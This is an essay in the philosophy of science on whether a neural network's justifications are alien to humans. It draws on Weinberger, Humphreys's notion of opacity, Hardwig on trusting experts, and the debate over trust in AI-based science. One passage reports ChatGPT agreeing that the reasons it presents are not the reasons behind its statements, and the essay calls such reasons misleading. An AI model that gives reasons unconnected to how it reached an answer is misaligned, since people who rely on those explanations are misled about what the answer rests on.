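# Machine justifications that humans cannot follow, and whether they are alien in kind

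## The claim that machine justification is alien

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Networks can read handwriting, beat champions at board games, detect disease in medical scans and write mathematical proofs. Often a network's answer is right but nobody can explain why the network gave it, because the answer comes from a long calculation that does not read as a set of reasons. Philosophers have usually held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the believer has a justification for it, something that makes the belief reasonable rather than a lucky guess. If the only justification for an answer is a calculation that no person can follow, it is unclear whether someone who trusts the answer knows that it is true.

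In April 2017 David Weinberger, a writer on technology who trained as a philosopher, argued that such people can have knowledge, but of a strange new sort. *Wired* carried his essay as "Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand", and he announced it on his blog under the shorter title *Alien knowledge* (2017). Broken into steps, the argument runs like this:

1. To know something, a person needs a justification for believing it.
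2. Some of what people now know rests on the outputs of neural networks.
3. No human can follow how those outputs arise.
4. This failure is unlike a layperson's failure to follow a string theorist, a physicist whose mathematics takes years to learn.
5. So the justification is alien, though not therefore wrong.

The claim depends mostly on the comparison with the string theorist. Machine justification, Weinberger wrote, is "not at all like human justification. It is alien." Within days, the designer Josh Clark discussed the passage in a post that borrowed the essay's title, *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand* (Clark, 2017). He took it to mean that machine-delivered truths differ in category from what people have always called knowledge. On this strong reading, the justification is alien in kind, so more time, memory or training would not bring it within human reach. On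 a weaker reading, the calculation is only very large and very unfamiliar.

The essay supports both readings. Weinberger says that a human brain cannot remember all the numbers inside a network or carry out its calculation, which is a point about size. He adds that a brain able to do both would still have learned nothing about the task, and the strong reading depends on this claim.

He also concludes that if knowledge includes its justification, and the justification now consists of models inside machines, then knowledge can no longer be a kind of mental content. It has to be partly out in the world, in the tools.

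### How Weinberger's view has changed

Weinberger has written about the subject many times, with changing emphasis. In a May 2017 blog post, he conceded that when a result is literally inexplicable, people may be unable to tell whether it rests on bias. That September, in *Representing the world* (2017), he attacked the old idea that knowing the world means having an accurate picture of it in one's head. An extract from his 2019 book *Everyday Chaos*, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center summarises in *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* (2019), describes a trade-off in which people gain powerful tools but give up their insistence on always understanding.

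By 2021, Weinberger was describing the world, more than the machine, as inexplicable. In an essay for Aeon that November, he described two attitudes people might take to models they cannot understand. They might tolerate inexplicability in exchange for useful predictions, or they might accept it as a truth about the world, which is too intricate for human rules to capture and which the models track in finer detail than people can. He clearly prefers the second. In a talk the same year, he moved further from the *Wired* headline by saying that a machine learning model contains no knowledge at all, according to DBTA's *David Weinberger Considers Knowledge in the Age of AI*.

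The Aeon essay also contains Weinberger's best argument for a difference in kind. People value a generalisation such as "smoking damages the lungs" because they can understand it, draw deductions from it and apply it to a new case. A network also generalises, since otherwise it would fail on every example outside its training data. But its generalisations are statistical, they may make no sense to a reader, and usually the only way to apply one is to run the network. Weinberger imagines a pattern of veins in the eye that predicts arthritis only when fifty other factors take particular values, and those values shift according to how the factors combine. Nobody could apply such a rule to a new patient without the network.

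Even so, the example is hard to follow only because it has many interconnected factors, and a creature with a better memory might manage fifty. The same doubt applies to *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023), where Weinberger supports research into making networks interpretable and grants that some things are inexplicable only because nobody has yet found the intelligible explanation. Those cases give no reason to call the explanation alien. Where he thinks nobody will find one, his reason is that the causes are too many and too closely connected for people to trace. That is a strong claim about human limits, but it doesn't amount to saying that machine justification is different in kind.

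His recent writing is milder about knowledge itself. In *Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2024), he imagines a doctor telling a healthy patient that a reliable but inexplicable system gives them a 75% chance of a heart attack within five years. The patient wants to fit this into a framework of what causes heart attacks, but cannot. Weinberger expects cases like this to change what people mean by knowing, but also writes that "We'll still look for justified true beliefs". In his May 2026 *KMWorld* column, *A Glorious Victory for KM!*, he keeps that requirement and adds that knowledge consists more of relationships among truths than of single statements. His book *Beautiful Particulars*, published in November 2026, returns to the Aeon essay's theme that AI draws attention to how things differ, where people had looked for what they have in common.

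### Knowledge, luck and understanding

The account of knowledge as justified true belief goes back to Plato and is meant to rule out luck. Someone who correctly guesses the winner of a horse race has a true belief but does not know, because nothing connected the guess to the result. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be true, and have good reasons behind it, and still be right by accident. For example, if a clock stopped at three yesterday, a woman who glances at it at three today has a sensible reason for her true belief about the time, but most people would deny that she knows it. Philosophers still disagree about what to add to the account. Huiren Bai sets that disagreement aside in *The Epistemology of Machine Learning* (2022), reasoning that the trouble with machines concerns justification, and argues that the justification for a network's output need not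 include being able to interpret the network. Bai also repeats Weinberger's contrast with the layperson in nearly the same words, without a new argument for it.

Understanding requires more than knowing. A patient can know, on a doctor's word, that a drug lowers blood pressure without understanding why it does. Weinberger's 2024 essay conflates the two when it credits Socrates with the view that a person who recites a justification without understanding it does not yet know. By that standard, nobody gets knowledge from an unreadable network, but people also get little from doctors, encyclopedias or engineers, so the argument against machines rules out more than its supporters want. It is better to keep knowledge and understanding separate. Perhaps a network can give people knowledge that something is so without giving them an understanding of why.

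Philosophers also disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that a justification must be something the believer can become aware of by reflection, and externalists deny this. Suppose two people in a room that is at 20 degrees each read that figure off a thermometer. The thermometers look exactly alike, but one works and the other jammed at 20 last week. The two people could discover all the same things by reflection, so an internalist will say that their beliefs are equally justified. Many externalists will say that only the belief based on the working thermometer is justified, because only that thermometer was responding to the temperature.

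Neither internalists nor externalists have to accept Weinberger's conclusion that knowledge is no longer mental content. An internalist will reply that a calculation nobody can become aware of is not the believer's justification, so either something else justifies the belief or nothing does. An externalist will accept that the justification depends on facts about the machine, but will still place the belief in someone's head, just as a belief about the temperature is in someone's head even if its justification depends on a thermometer on the wall working properly. To reach his conclusion, Weinberger has to treat the justification as part of the knowledge, so that if the justification is outside the head, the knowledge must be too.

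Weinberger draws on the extended mind theory of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which holds that tools can form part of a person's thinking. His example is an ancient shepherd who cannot count and keeps a pebble for each sheep. This is a good example of thinking with tools, but the shepherd knows what each pebble stands for, and Weinberger himself says that people had never before relied on aids to knowledge that they could not read or check in this way. So the example does little to show that an unreadable calculation can be part of what somebody knows.

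### How a network turns an input into an output

The smallest case is a single artificial neuron with two inputs. Let the inputs be the darkness of two neighbouring pixels in a picture, from 0 for white to 1 for black. The neuron has a weight for each input and one extra number, the bias. The computer multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results together with the bias, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. With weights of 2 and −3, a bias of −0.2, a left pixel of 0.8 and a right pixel of 0.3:

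total = (2 × 0.8) + (−3 × 0.3) − 0.2 = 1.6 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.5

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62

If we swap the pixels, so that the left is 0.3 and the right is 0.8, the total becomes 0.6 − 2.4 − 0.2 = −2, and the output drops to about 0.12. It is easy to see that this neuron is a crude edge detector, because its output is high when the left pixel is dark and the right one is light.

Training sets the weights automatically, by showing the network examples with known answers and adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the right answer for the first picture was 1. The output of 0.62 was then 0.38 too low. A common rule multiplies that shortfall by a small step size, say 0.5, and by each input, then adds the result to the matching weight. The weights move to about 2.15 and −2.94, and the bias, which is treated as a weight whose input is always 1, moves to −0.01.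 Given the same picture again, the neuron outputs 0.70. Training repeats this over a great many examples.

A small network for reading handwritten digits takes a scan of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 inputs. If these feed a layer of 100 neurons, which feeds 10 output neurons, one for each digit, the network has 79,510 weights and biases, and processing one scan takes 79,400 multiplications. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

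Every one of those steps is arithmetic that a schoolchild could check with a calculator, so anything alien in a network must lie in what the steps amount to together. The edge detector's two weights are easy to put into words, but the 784 weights of one neuron in the digit reader often are not, and that neuron's contribution depends on what the other 99 are doing. A person asked to describe an 8 will mention two loops, one on top of the other. Training rewards the network only for right answers, so nothing in its 79,510 numbers has to correspond to a loop.

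### What "the machine's justification" refers to

So far "the machine's justification" has meant this calculation. It could also mean any reasons the system states, a proof or other product that people can check for themselves, or the track record of the system's earlier outputs. Whether the justification is alien depends a great deal on which meaning a person has in mind, as Weinberger's main example, AlphaGo, shows.

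AlphaGo is a program that the company DeepMind built to play Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It learned from thirty million positions in 160,000 games between people, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. (In the Aeon essay Weinberger says that the best Go player in history learned without anyone telling it the rules. AlphaGo did have the rules, as his 2017 essay says.)

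The claim is plausible if the justification for a move is the internal computation. As Weinberger says, AlphaGo offers players no maxims to learn from, and someone who traced every weight behind a move would learn nothing about Go. But the claim is weakened by AlphaGo's use of search. Its networks suggest moves and estimate who is winning, while a search procedure plays out replies and counter-replies, as human players do when they read ahead. Weinberger's own comparison also weakens his case. He says that a diagram of a human player's neural states would not explain the player's move either. He is right, but that makes human players as alien as AlphaGo at the level of neurons and weights. The contrast appears only when he compares the machine's weights with the human's reasons, which are different sorts of thing.

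AlphaGo's output includes no reasons, so there are none to call alien. A language model's output can include reasons in ordinary English, but they may have little to do with how the model produced its answer. In another *KMWorld* column, *Conversation With an AI About Knowledge* (2025), Weinberger suggested to ChatGPT that the reasons it presents "aren't the reasons you made your statement". ChatGPT's reply agreed, but this doesn't settle the question, because the reply was generated text of the same kind he was asking about. Reasons that don't match the process behind them are misleading, which is a different fault from being alien.

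Anyone who knows the rules of Go can go through the moves of a finished game, score the final board and see who won. But they cannot check that a given move was the best one available, because the game could have continued in far too many ways. The claim that machine justification is alien looks weakest for mathematical proofs, because the written steps support the theorem no matter who or what found them. A reader who has checked the steps doesn't need to know how they were found.

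Machines can also be judged by their track record, which is not an alien kind of justification, since people rank human players by their wins too. Weinberger accepts AlphaGo's victories as a way of checking that its outputs probably count as knowledge. But track records have ordinary weaknesses, and his essay gives examples. One model predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die more accurately overall than models built by hand, but it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients had survived because hospitals put them straight into intensive care, and a hospital that went by the model's overall score alone might have sent them home. An armillary sphere from 1593, a model of the heavens made of nested rings, correctly shows where the planets will appear but has the Earth at the centre of everything. That a thoroughly wrong model can predict well is a reason to be cautious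 about Weinberger's suggestion that the machines "may be closer to the truth" than people about how things are.

The record of wins also exposes a gap in the argument. It justifies the belief that AlphaGo's next move will be strong, and that justification is easy to follow even though nobody can follow the calculation that picked the move. Weinberger can conclude that the justification is alien only if the calculation itself justifies the belief, which his essay assumes without argument.

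## Ways in which a justification can be out of reach

Even if the calculation inside a network justifies its answer, people may be unable to follow it for different reasons. Philosophers of science had studied this problem for more than a decade before Weinberger's essay, because computer simulations raise it too. A simulation calculates, step by step, how something such as the climate will change over time, and no scientist can check every step.

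### Opaque and essentially opaque

Most later work starts from two definitions in the philosopher Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Two colleagues had argued that simulations raise hardly any new philosophical problems. Humphreys replied that philosophers had nearly always studied knowledge as something that people produce and check, whereas in many sciences machines now do parts of this work better than people. He used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the resulting problem of how to understand and evaluate methods that "transcend our own abilities".

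Opacity is one part of the predicament, and Humphreys defined two grades of it:

- A process is *opaque* to X at time t if and only if, at t, X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements".
- A process is *essentially opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

A process is opaque to a knower, human or not, if the knower is missing even one epistemically relevant element of it. What counts as relevant varies from process to process, but roughly it is whatever matters to whether the knower should believe the result. By that standard, nearly every process is opaque to nearly everyone. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* makes the definitions more useful by treating opacity as a matter of degree. People can reduce ordinary opacity by learning more about the process, but essential opacity limits how far they can get, because it depends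 on what kind of knower they are rather than on what they currently know.

In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge describes a further level of opacity that he and Paul Grünke added. They call a process fundamentally opaque if no one could know every relevant element, not even Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that could work out the whole future from the present. One real case may be a particle's exact velocity in David Bohm's version of quantum theory, which no experiment could reveal. A neural network is not fundamentally opaque, because the demon could go through all its arithmetic, and all its training too if it had the data and the starting weights. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses "deep opacity" for a different problem, which even the best experts could not remove, because nobody can know in advance what future methods might reveal about people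 from their data.

Humphreys called simulations essentially opaque because their computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. Large networks are essentially opaque to humans in this sense, but not in any stronger sense. Because this opacity comes from limits on human speed and capacity, it gives little support to the strong reading of Weinberger's claim.

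### Steps of a justification

Humphreys was vague about which elements are relevant. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, replaced them with the steps of a justification. They reasoned that a process with epistemically relevant elements must be more than "a causal process or a mere sequence of events", so it must be something like an argument, with premises, steps and a conclusion. In their version, a process is opaque to someone who lacks access to the steps and cannot survey them, meaning check them all in a finite time. They read "impossible" in a common-sense way, as what people with finite time, space and minds cannot do. They still think people can be justified in believing an opaque simulation if the process is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism.

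This rewording suits simulations better than networks. A climate simulation starts from equations that scientists already have reasons to believe, and each step draws a consequence from them. Someone who checked every step would have an argument that the sea will rise by about a certain amount if the equations hold. But a network's weights aren't premises that anybody had a reason to believe. Someone who checks every multiplication in a network that labels a scan as cancerous has shown only that the network gives that label, not that the patient has cancer.

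*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) argues against all definitions of opacity that rely on unknown steps. Its example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, which in one study predicted that the sea would rise 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. The number of steps in that simulation depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a large chunk of the computation, there are few of them, scientists can know their results, and the simulation isn't opaque. If a step is a single addition, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters, since people use instruments without knowing every detail of how they work.

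Beisbart grants that Durán and Formanek escape this dilemma, because nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however one divides it. But then opacity is only the familiar problem of confirming that a program solves its equations correctly, which programmers tackle by running it on problems with known answers. He also thinks their definition is too narrow, since a person might know all the steps and still not understand the result. He instead defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition fits neural networks well.

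### Which features of a network make it opaque

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity in neural networks as part of an attempt to find out what causes it. A network is inference-opaque if an expert who inspects it cannot say why, in general, it turns its inputs into its outputs, and training-opaque if the expert cannot say how the training data produced its weights.

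His test for a cause is to take a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a short chain of if-then questions), add one feature of neural networks, and see whether the model becomes opaque. He tries five features:

- **Size.** A tree with a million nested questions would defeat anyone, so size is enough to cause inference-opacity. It isn't enough for training-opacity, because even in a huge tree it can be easy to work out how the data set any one number.
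- **Continuous values.** Simple models that use probabilities are easy to follow.
- **Nonlinearity**, which means that outputs do not rise in simple proportion to inputs. Tax brackets work like this and people cope.
- **Internal quantities with no given meaning.** Scientists often combine several measurements into one new quantity, as when they multiply mass by velocity to get momentum, and this needn't make anything harder to follow.
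- **Incremental training**, in which each batch of examples shifts the weights a little. This is enough to cause training-opacity if the order of the examples affects the result.

The edge detector described earlier shows how the order of training examples affects the final weights. If it trains on the picture with the dark left pixel (correct answer 1) and then on the mirror image (correct answer 0), its weights end at about 2.13 and −3.00, with a bias of −0.09. If it sees the same two pictures in the opposite order, the weights end at about 2.14 and −2.99, with a bias of −0.06. After millions of examples, nobody could tell from the final numbers what effect each example had.

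A complete record of training might not help much either. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) point out that designers have full access to the learning process and still cannot explain much of what happens in it. They compare training to complex natural systems, in which small early differences can grow into large ones. Training involves feedback and is sensitive to the starting weights and the data. They think removing these features would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be permanent.

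Søgaard found no small model that was inference-opaque, and he suggests that none exist. If he is right, people fail to follow networks because the networks are big, and only the weak reading of Weinberger's claim could still be true.

There is some evidence against him. Boge says that even in small networks, which people could inspect completely, it is not clear at first what the individual units contribute, and he concludes that complexity isn't the only cause. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, provides a more detailed case. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a set of tiny networks released in January 2026. One of them has 432 weights and finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into understanding this network but did not fully understand it. The largest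 one they thought they more or less understood had 32 weights.

One run of the 432-weight network takes 2,880 multiplications. A person with a calculator could do them in eight hours at ten seconds each, so the difficulty can't be that there are too many steps to carry out.

However, ARC sets a high standard, because it counts a network as fully understood only if someone can work out its accuracy from the structure of its weights, with almost nothing left over as coincidence. The researchers did work out what several of the neurons do, and used the idea to build by hand a larger network that is 99% accurate. Søgaard could also reply that 432 numbers are already more than anyone can hold in mind, so the network isn't small in the sense he needs. This seems reasonable, but it means a network can be too big to understand long before it is too big to calculate.

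### Four conditions that pass for one

"We cannot follow it" can describe at least four situations. Facchini and Termine, who have their own division into access, link and semantic opacity, complain that most explainable AI researchers call a system opaque only by comparison with older systems they assume are transparent. Asking what would have to change before people could follow a justification is more informative.

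**A justification can have too many steps.** To simulate 400 years of climate in half-hour steps, the climate model HadCM3 needs about seven million time steps, each with many calculations. A person could understand any one calculation but lacks the time and memory to follow them all. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) uses Humphreys's notion of opacity in this sense and notes that such opacity affects all users equally.

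**The steps are hidden or unknown.** To work out a neuron's output, a computer must calculate a quantity such as e^(−0.5). Programmers usually leave this to a ready-made function, which approximates the answer by a method that, as Boge notes, its users normally do not see. Sometimes the steps are hidden deliberately. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes corporate and state secrecy, and users' lack of technical training, from the opacity that comes with the nature and scale of machine learning. Secrecy and lack of training are not alien in kind, because disclosure and teaching would remove them.

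**The steps use concepts that people lack.** In ARC's 432-weight network, one neuron roughly tracks how far the latest number falls short of the largest number so far, leaving out the number just before the latest. Probably no language has a word for that, but an English phrase can express it, and once the researchers had the phrase they could follow that part of the calculation. The worry is that a machine might use an untranslatable concept, one that no phrase would capture.

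Philosophers were discussing that possibility before Weinberger's essay. Humphreys mentioned "alien categories" in a 2009 footnote. In a 2017 paper, he and Rafael Alvarado asked whether some representations inside machines are "permanently unknowable" (quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, 2026). In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define an alien concept as one that a machine uses but that humans neither have nor could acquire through effort, translation or good explanation.

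**The steps are causes, not reasons.** Beisbart points out that the same run of a simulation can be described as a sequence of climate states, as a series of computations, or as electricity moving through hardware. The laws of circuits explain why the machine ended in the state that stands for 0.44 metres, but they give us no reason to expect the sea to rise. Similarly, a complete account of a pocket calculator's voltages would explain why it shows 56 for 7 × 8, and an equally complete account would explain why a faulty calculator shows 54. Because the same kind of physical account can be given whether the answer is right or wrong, it cannot justify believing the answer, however detailed it is.

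Only missing concepts and missing reasons could make a justification alien in kind. Weinberger's examples mostly show that there are too many steps.

### A human with unlimited time and memory

On one definition, a justification is alien in kind if even a human with unlimited time and memory could not follow it, since the obstacle then cannot be its size.

The idealisation has to be a large one. Reading the weights of a network with a trillion parameters, at one per second, would take

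1,000,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,557,600 seconds per year ≈ 31,700 years.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Zachary Lipton, 2016) describes a strict standard of transparency, under which a person should be able to go through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Going through the 79,510 numbers in the digit reader described earlier would take 22 hours at one per second. The imaginary human meets a weaker version of this standard that sets no time limit.

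Humphreys would object to this test. He calls it a "philosophical fantasy" to talk about a computer that calculates everything in no time, and he wants philosophers of science to study what people can do in practice. A human with unlimited memory doesn't have a human's nature, so this person's success isn't evidence of what is essentially opaque to real people. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a network therefore has good reason to ignore the test. But the claim that a justification is alien in kind is about the justification, not people's limits, so removing those limits is a sensible way to examine it. Humphreys accepts such idealisations when the aim is to show that some knowledge is impossible even in principle.

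The result depends on what "follow" means. If following a calculation means carrying it out, the unlimited human can follow any calculation a digital computer performs, given enough time and paper. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy compares people, who can hold about seven items in short-term memory, with a machine that can hold a trillion. He concludes that people will be unable to comprehend some machine explanations in practice, although in theory they could with infinite time. In this sense of "follow", no computer's calculation is alien in kind, and the strong reading of Weinberger's claim is false. This shows little about justification, though, because the unlimited human could just as easily carry out the calculations of a network that is always wrong.

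Seeing a calculation as a reason is harder than following it. A child can do long division perfectly without knowing why the procedure gives the right answer. Similarly, someone can follow the edge detector's calculation from the two pixel values to 0.62 without noticing that its weights make the output high for just the kind of edge the neuron is there to detect. They see the calculation as a reason once they notice this, because it connects the arithmetic to the truth of the answer, which no amount of extra arithmetic would do.

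Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan, who knows all the relevant details of a simulation's computations and has checked that they are correct. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but she may not realise that the earlier value was the reason for the later one. She may also not know what would have happened if one of the computations had gone differently. Humphreys quotes a similar thought from the physicist Steven Weinberg, that someone whose computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water would have "a mountain of computer tape" and no obvious way to find turbulence or temperature in it.

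Researchers are in much the same position with neural networks. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people can inspect anything inside the trained network. Yet they understand it far less well than they understand the code. ARC's researchers were almost in Susan's position in real life with the 432-weight network.

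Still, Susan has only checked the computation. Someone with unlimited time could also rerun it with any number changed, remember every result, look for patterns and invent concepts to describe them. Beisbart considers the objection that scientists can learn what would have happened by running further simulations, and replies that this takes a lot of computing time, so understanding remains difficult. That reply works for real scientists, but it doesn't apply to someone with unlimited time.

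Nobody has shown whether an investigation like that must eventually succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that it would, for at least some class of intelligent systems. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that humans can understand everything important about how such a system behaves, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. They acknowledge that they offer no argument for the conjecture, but they follow the physicist David Deutsch in comparing it with the fact that any universal computer can imitate any other. That fact concerns carrying out calculations, which the unlimited human can do anyway. It doesn't show that someone who can carry out a calculation can also come to see why its answer is right.

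Failure would not prove that the justification was alien either. If the unlimited human studied a network for a million years and never saw why its answers were right, the network might rely on an untranslatable concept, in which case the strong reading is correct. But the weights might also contain no reason to find. Someone could memorise a whole telephone directory without learning why any number in it is correct, because the reason lies in how the publisher collected the numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes just memorise answers. The reason to believe such an answer lies in the memorised examples, which people may well be able to read.

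## How this differs from a layperson trusting an expert

Most people think a layperson can reasonably believe Weinberger's string theorist without being able to follow the physics. If trusting a network is the same kind of trust, the network's justification is no more alien than the physicist's.

### Believing on someone else's grounds

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could have looked into any one of them, but not all of them in one lifetime. Philosophers call it epistemic dependence when someone believes something because another person or system has grounds for it that they lack.

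Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally trust an expert. Suppose A is a cancer researcher who has studied the trials of laetrile, a supposed cancer cure, and has evidence that it doesn't work. B has not read the trials, but has good reasons to believe that A has done the necessary research. Hardwig concludes that B can rationally believe laetrile doesn't work, even if B could never understand the trials. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

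The layperson B's reasons for believing the expert A are unusual because they are not evidence about laetrile. Learning that A has studied the drug does not strengthen the case against it. Hardwig therefore adds the condition that, however many people pass a claim along, the chain has to end with someone "who possesses the necessary evidence". This condition makes neural networks a hard case.

He also thinks laypeople should usually not make up their own minds on expert matters, because a little reading will only give them cruder beliefs. They can ask questions, and may catch an obvious quack, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether an objection is any good. The main exception is when they have reason to think the expert is lying, biased or covering for colleagues.

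Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, explained to him how the team had worked. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved short-lived particles called charmed particles. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require.

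Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows such a result. Perhaps a person can know it "vicariously", without having the evidence or even fully understanding the claim, or perhaps only the community knows it. Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, proposes that individual experts can know collectively produced results without relying solely on a colleague's word. On all these views, people have the evidence, even if no one person has all of it.

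### The argument for a difference

Someone who thinks networks are different can accept everything Hardwig says and argue that a network breaks the chain:

1. When a layperson reasonably trusts an expert, someone grasps the reasons for what the expert says.
2. Other people can question that person and hold them to account.
3. The layperson could in principle learn the subject and grasp the reasons too.
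4. None of this is true of the output of a deep network, meaning one with many layers.
5. So relying on a deep network is not ordinary dependence on an expert.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that depending on a human expert is acceptable because someone in the community still has the understanding, and others can question and contest that person. If no human understands an AI system's output, the community's understanding has a gap.

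The claim that the layperson could learn the subject is the easiest to attack. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus, and suspected that no amount of time and effort would give him the evidence for relativity. If he was still rational to believe in relativity, that can't be because he could learn it. Weinberger might reply that some humans can learn relativity, even if Hardwig couldn't. In Humphreys's terms, the theory was opaque to Hardwig but is not essentially opaque to humans. However, a layperson is reassured because somebody has already grasped the reasons. If people could understand a theory but nobody yet did, the layperson would have no expert to trust.

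So it matters more whether anyone does grasp the reasons. Large collaborations are a hard case, because nobody grasped all the reasons for the charm result. But each part of the work had someone who understood it. The people who measured the photographs knew why their measurements mattered and could explain this to the others. By contrast, if the digit-reading network described earlier were shared out among 100 people, one for each neuron in its first layer, each person could do their neuron's arithmetic but might have no idea what it contributed to the answer. Heidari and Mohseni likewise allow a group's understanding to be spread among its members, but say that it becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything.

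Medicine raises a different difficulty. As Heidari and Mohseni point out, doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without completely understanding how they worked, and they still prescribe lithium without completely understanding how it works. Nobody can fully explain why lithium helps, but people do understand the clinical trial evidence that it helps. "The reasons" can therefore mean the reasons why something is so or the reasons to believe that it is so, and Hardwig's condition requires only reasons to believe. The people who test a network may have such reasons in its track record, as with AlphaGo's wins, even if nobody understands what happens inside it.

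The fact that people can't question a network or hold it to account isn't enough to show that its justifications are alien. They can't do this with a thermometer either, and nobody calls a temperature reading alien. But somebody understands how a thermometer works and can answer for it. Anyone who argues that a network's justifications are alien therefore needs to show that nobody can do the same for the network.

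### Whether anyone can answer for an opaque tool

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that social epistemology, the study of how people get knowledge from and with one another, has no satisfactory account of science that relies on AI. She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which she says is widely accepted in the field. On this view, scientists have to trust their colleagues because they cannot check everything their colleagues do.

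Trust here means more than reliance. Someone who relies on a rope is disappointed if it snaps, but a colleague who invents data betrays the people who trusted them. Only someone who can take responsibility for their actions can betray anyone. Scientists trust their colleagues to follow accepted procedures, report truthfully, not steal ideas, and make acceptable value judgements, for example about how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences. Peer review, training and careful records let scientists check one another's work, but these checks work only if the people who carry them out are honest too.

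People who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and a biologist who doesn't understand a microscope trusts the people who do. Koskinen argues that essentially opaque AI has no equivalent experts, because even its developers don't know all the relevant elements of its process. Scientists who use it therefore depend on something that cannot take responsibility, and no person can take "full, informed responsibility" on its behalf.

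She finds no solution in the existing literature. She says Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism describes quite well what scientists do, but it concerns reliance and leaves out responsibility. Another idea is to treat the scientist and the program as a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for both. The philosophers Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require the human part of such an agent to be able to respond when something goes wrong. A scientist would probably notice if an image classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake. Andy Clark doesn't require such monitoring, but he does require the user to accept the tool's outputs more or less automatically, which researchers don't do with opaque AI.

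Koskinen concludes that philosophers lack a satisfactory account of how trust works in AI-based science, but she doesn't conclude that its results fail to be knowledge. A mismatch between an account of trust and a successful practice could also mean that the account is wrong, and her critics think it is, at least as she states it.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, gives AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. This is a DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and scientists rely on it even though nobody understands everything it picked up in training. Ortmann argues that they don't need trust for this, only reliability. Tests have to establish convincingly that the program is reliable for the purpose at hand, and trustworthy researchers have to have done the tests properly. (Scientists mostly do not test the individual predictions before building on them, according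 to Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*.)

This moves the trust to the evaluators. They can lie or cut corners, and they have reputations to lose, so they are the accountable people Koskinen wants. But they can answer for less than the maker of a microscope can. They can report that a program did well on certain kinds of protein, but if they don't know why it did well, they can't be confident about where it will start to fail. That seems enough to justify relying on the program for proteins like those in the tests, but far from enough for very different ones.

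Heidari and Mohseni reply to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding. This is a good reason for scientists to keep studying what their programs have found. But with this reply they give up the argument that trusting a machine differs from trusting an expert as far as knowledge is concerned, and a layperson who takes an expert's word doesn't get understanding either.

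Another reply concerns what it means to take responsibility for a tool. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, distinguishes two meanings. Taking responsibility could mean fully understanding how the tool works inside, or it could mean being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Developers can take responsibility for opaque AI in the second, weaker sense, and Peters thinks the first asks too much. Parents are commonly liable for damage done by a three-year-old, even though the child's brain is more complex than any AI system. Scientists' own minds are also opaque to them, so if responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for a conclusion. An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) likewise points out that human minds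 are often opaque to one another in the relevant sense.

The example of the child is weaker than it looks, because a parent who pays for a broken window takes responsibility for the damage but gives the neighbours no reason to believe the child's story about who threw the ball. Koskinen made a similar distinction in a May 2024 response. She agreed that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for their tools, but held that they may still be unable to take informed responsibility for the tools as sources of knowledge.

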